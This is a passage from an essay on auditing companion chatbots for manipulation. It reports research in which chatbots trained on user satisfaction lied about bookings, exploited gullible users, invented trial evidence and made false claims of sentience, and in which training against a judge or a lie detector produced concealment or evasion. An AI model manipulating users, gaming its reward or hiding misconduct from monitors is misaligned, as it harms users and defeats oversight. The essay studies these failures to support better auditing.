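- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

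The second result is more worrying for an auditor because a user who was talked out of a trip may never suspect anything, whereas one who was lied to about a flight will find out at the airport and be furious.

Simulated feedback is a crude substitute for feedback from real users, and Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected harmful behaviour. The background information they provided often included hints that the exploitable users were gullible, but the chatbot still learned to target such users without those hints.

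Later work suggests that the danger varies greatly with the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of these tasks and trained 11 models of different sizes. Half of the simulated users were exploitable. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy task (a rank correlation of –0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the general advice and politics tasks (0.81 and 0.72). The link between size and exploitation disappeared when the researchers told the model in the general advice task that it was a therapist.

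Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models could earn high rewards safely, for example by asking the user a question. So training on user satisfaction can lead to manipulation but doesn't have to. Several models that showed no exploitation at the start differed widely by the end, so a developer can't rely on a clean test before training. All 11 models were small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

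This can happen even when the audience isn't vulnerable. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Where disinformation rose, the audience preferred the posts, so there was no anger to detect.

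In the real chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and such messages may be more common when people are already absorbed in a conversation. Still, a developer that rewarded longer conversations would risk rewarding false claims to be conscious, which a lonely user might enjoy.

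### What a penalty can remove

Penalties can still be useful. In the farewell scores, a weight of 1 is enough to make restraint and neglect score lower than the neutral goodbye. Together, these two made up almost a third of the tactics that coders found in the audit, and they are among the most distressing. If a companion no longer threatened suicide when a user tried to leave, she would be much better off, even if it still teased her with "one more thing".

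A developer can also penalise the manipulation itself instead of the user's reaction to it. Add a fixed penalty, v, for any farewell that coders judge manipulative, and the hook scores:

1.31 + 0.09w − v

With w at 1, the neutral goodbye now wins whenever v is above 1.40. No amount of concern about churn could achieve this.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty of this kind. Models played prosecutors in historical London trials and tried to persuade another language model, the juror, to convict. When the only reward was the change in the juror's belief, the models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six with a stubborn juror. The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of coercive or distorting strategy that a judge model found. The penalty reduced the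 average number of such strategies by 56.7% in one model and 55.3% in another. Showing the models clean examples beforehand increased the reductions to 72.1% and 60.5%.

Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as threats and pressure to change one's mind. Distortive strategies, such as false information and misrepresentation, were harder to remove. The penalty also made the models less persuasive than they might have been without it, which a company would see as a drawback.

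The result is encouraging, but the same judge model assigned the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so some of the decline might reflect manipulation that the judge no longer detected. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) describes the same problem in coding agents, where a fall in detected cheating looks the same whether training has removed the cheating or concealed it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the conditions.

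### Keeping the audit separate

A signal keeps more of its value if the developer doesn't optimise against it. For user anger, that would require several things:

- The developer leaves hostile replies, repeated goodbyes and regret surveys out of the data it uses to train or filter the chatbot.
- Product teams have no targets or bonuses tied to these measures, and don't choose between versions by comparing them.
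- An independent group holds the results and decides when to raise an alarm.
- The coders or models that judge manipulation in the audit are different from those that supply penalties in training. Eshuijs and colleagues took this precaution by using one model to reward the chatbots and another to evaluate them.

Churn is the hardest signal to protect from optimisation, because reducing churn is the same as increasing retention. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the measure that companies often aim to optimise, and few subscription businesses would agree to ignore it. An auditor should therefore assume that the company has already selected against whatever makes customers leave. Repeated goodbyes are easier to keep out of the optimisation target, though a company that rewards long conversations may encourage them by accident.

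Signals can also enter training indirectly. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more thumbs-down ratings were less likely to remain active, so a model trained on either ratings or retention would learn something about the other. They also propose using their heart-reaction model, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. The developer would then be using one signal to train, evaluate and help approve the chatbot, leaving no independent measure of users' reactions.

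Completely separating the anger signal from product changes would be pointless, because measuring anger protects users only if the company acts on it. But every fix made in response to anger makes the signal somewhat less useful. If the company rewords a farewell message until the complaints stop, it is optimising against anger by hand. It would do better to identify the tactic users objected to, remove every message that fits the written definition of that tactic, including those that drew no complaints, and have coders check a fresh sample for tactics that have replaced it.

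Outsiders would have trouble confirming any of this from the chatbot's public behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harm, and that detecting it may require testing the model on the kinds of conversations it was trained on, which only the developer has. An outside auditor would need access to those conversations, the reward rules and the criteria for releasing new versions.
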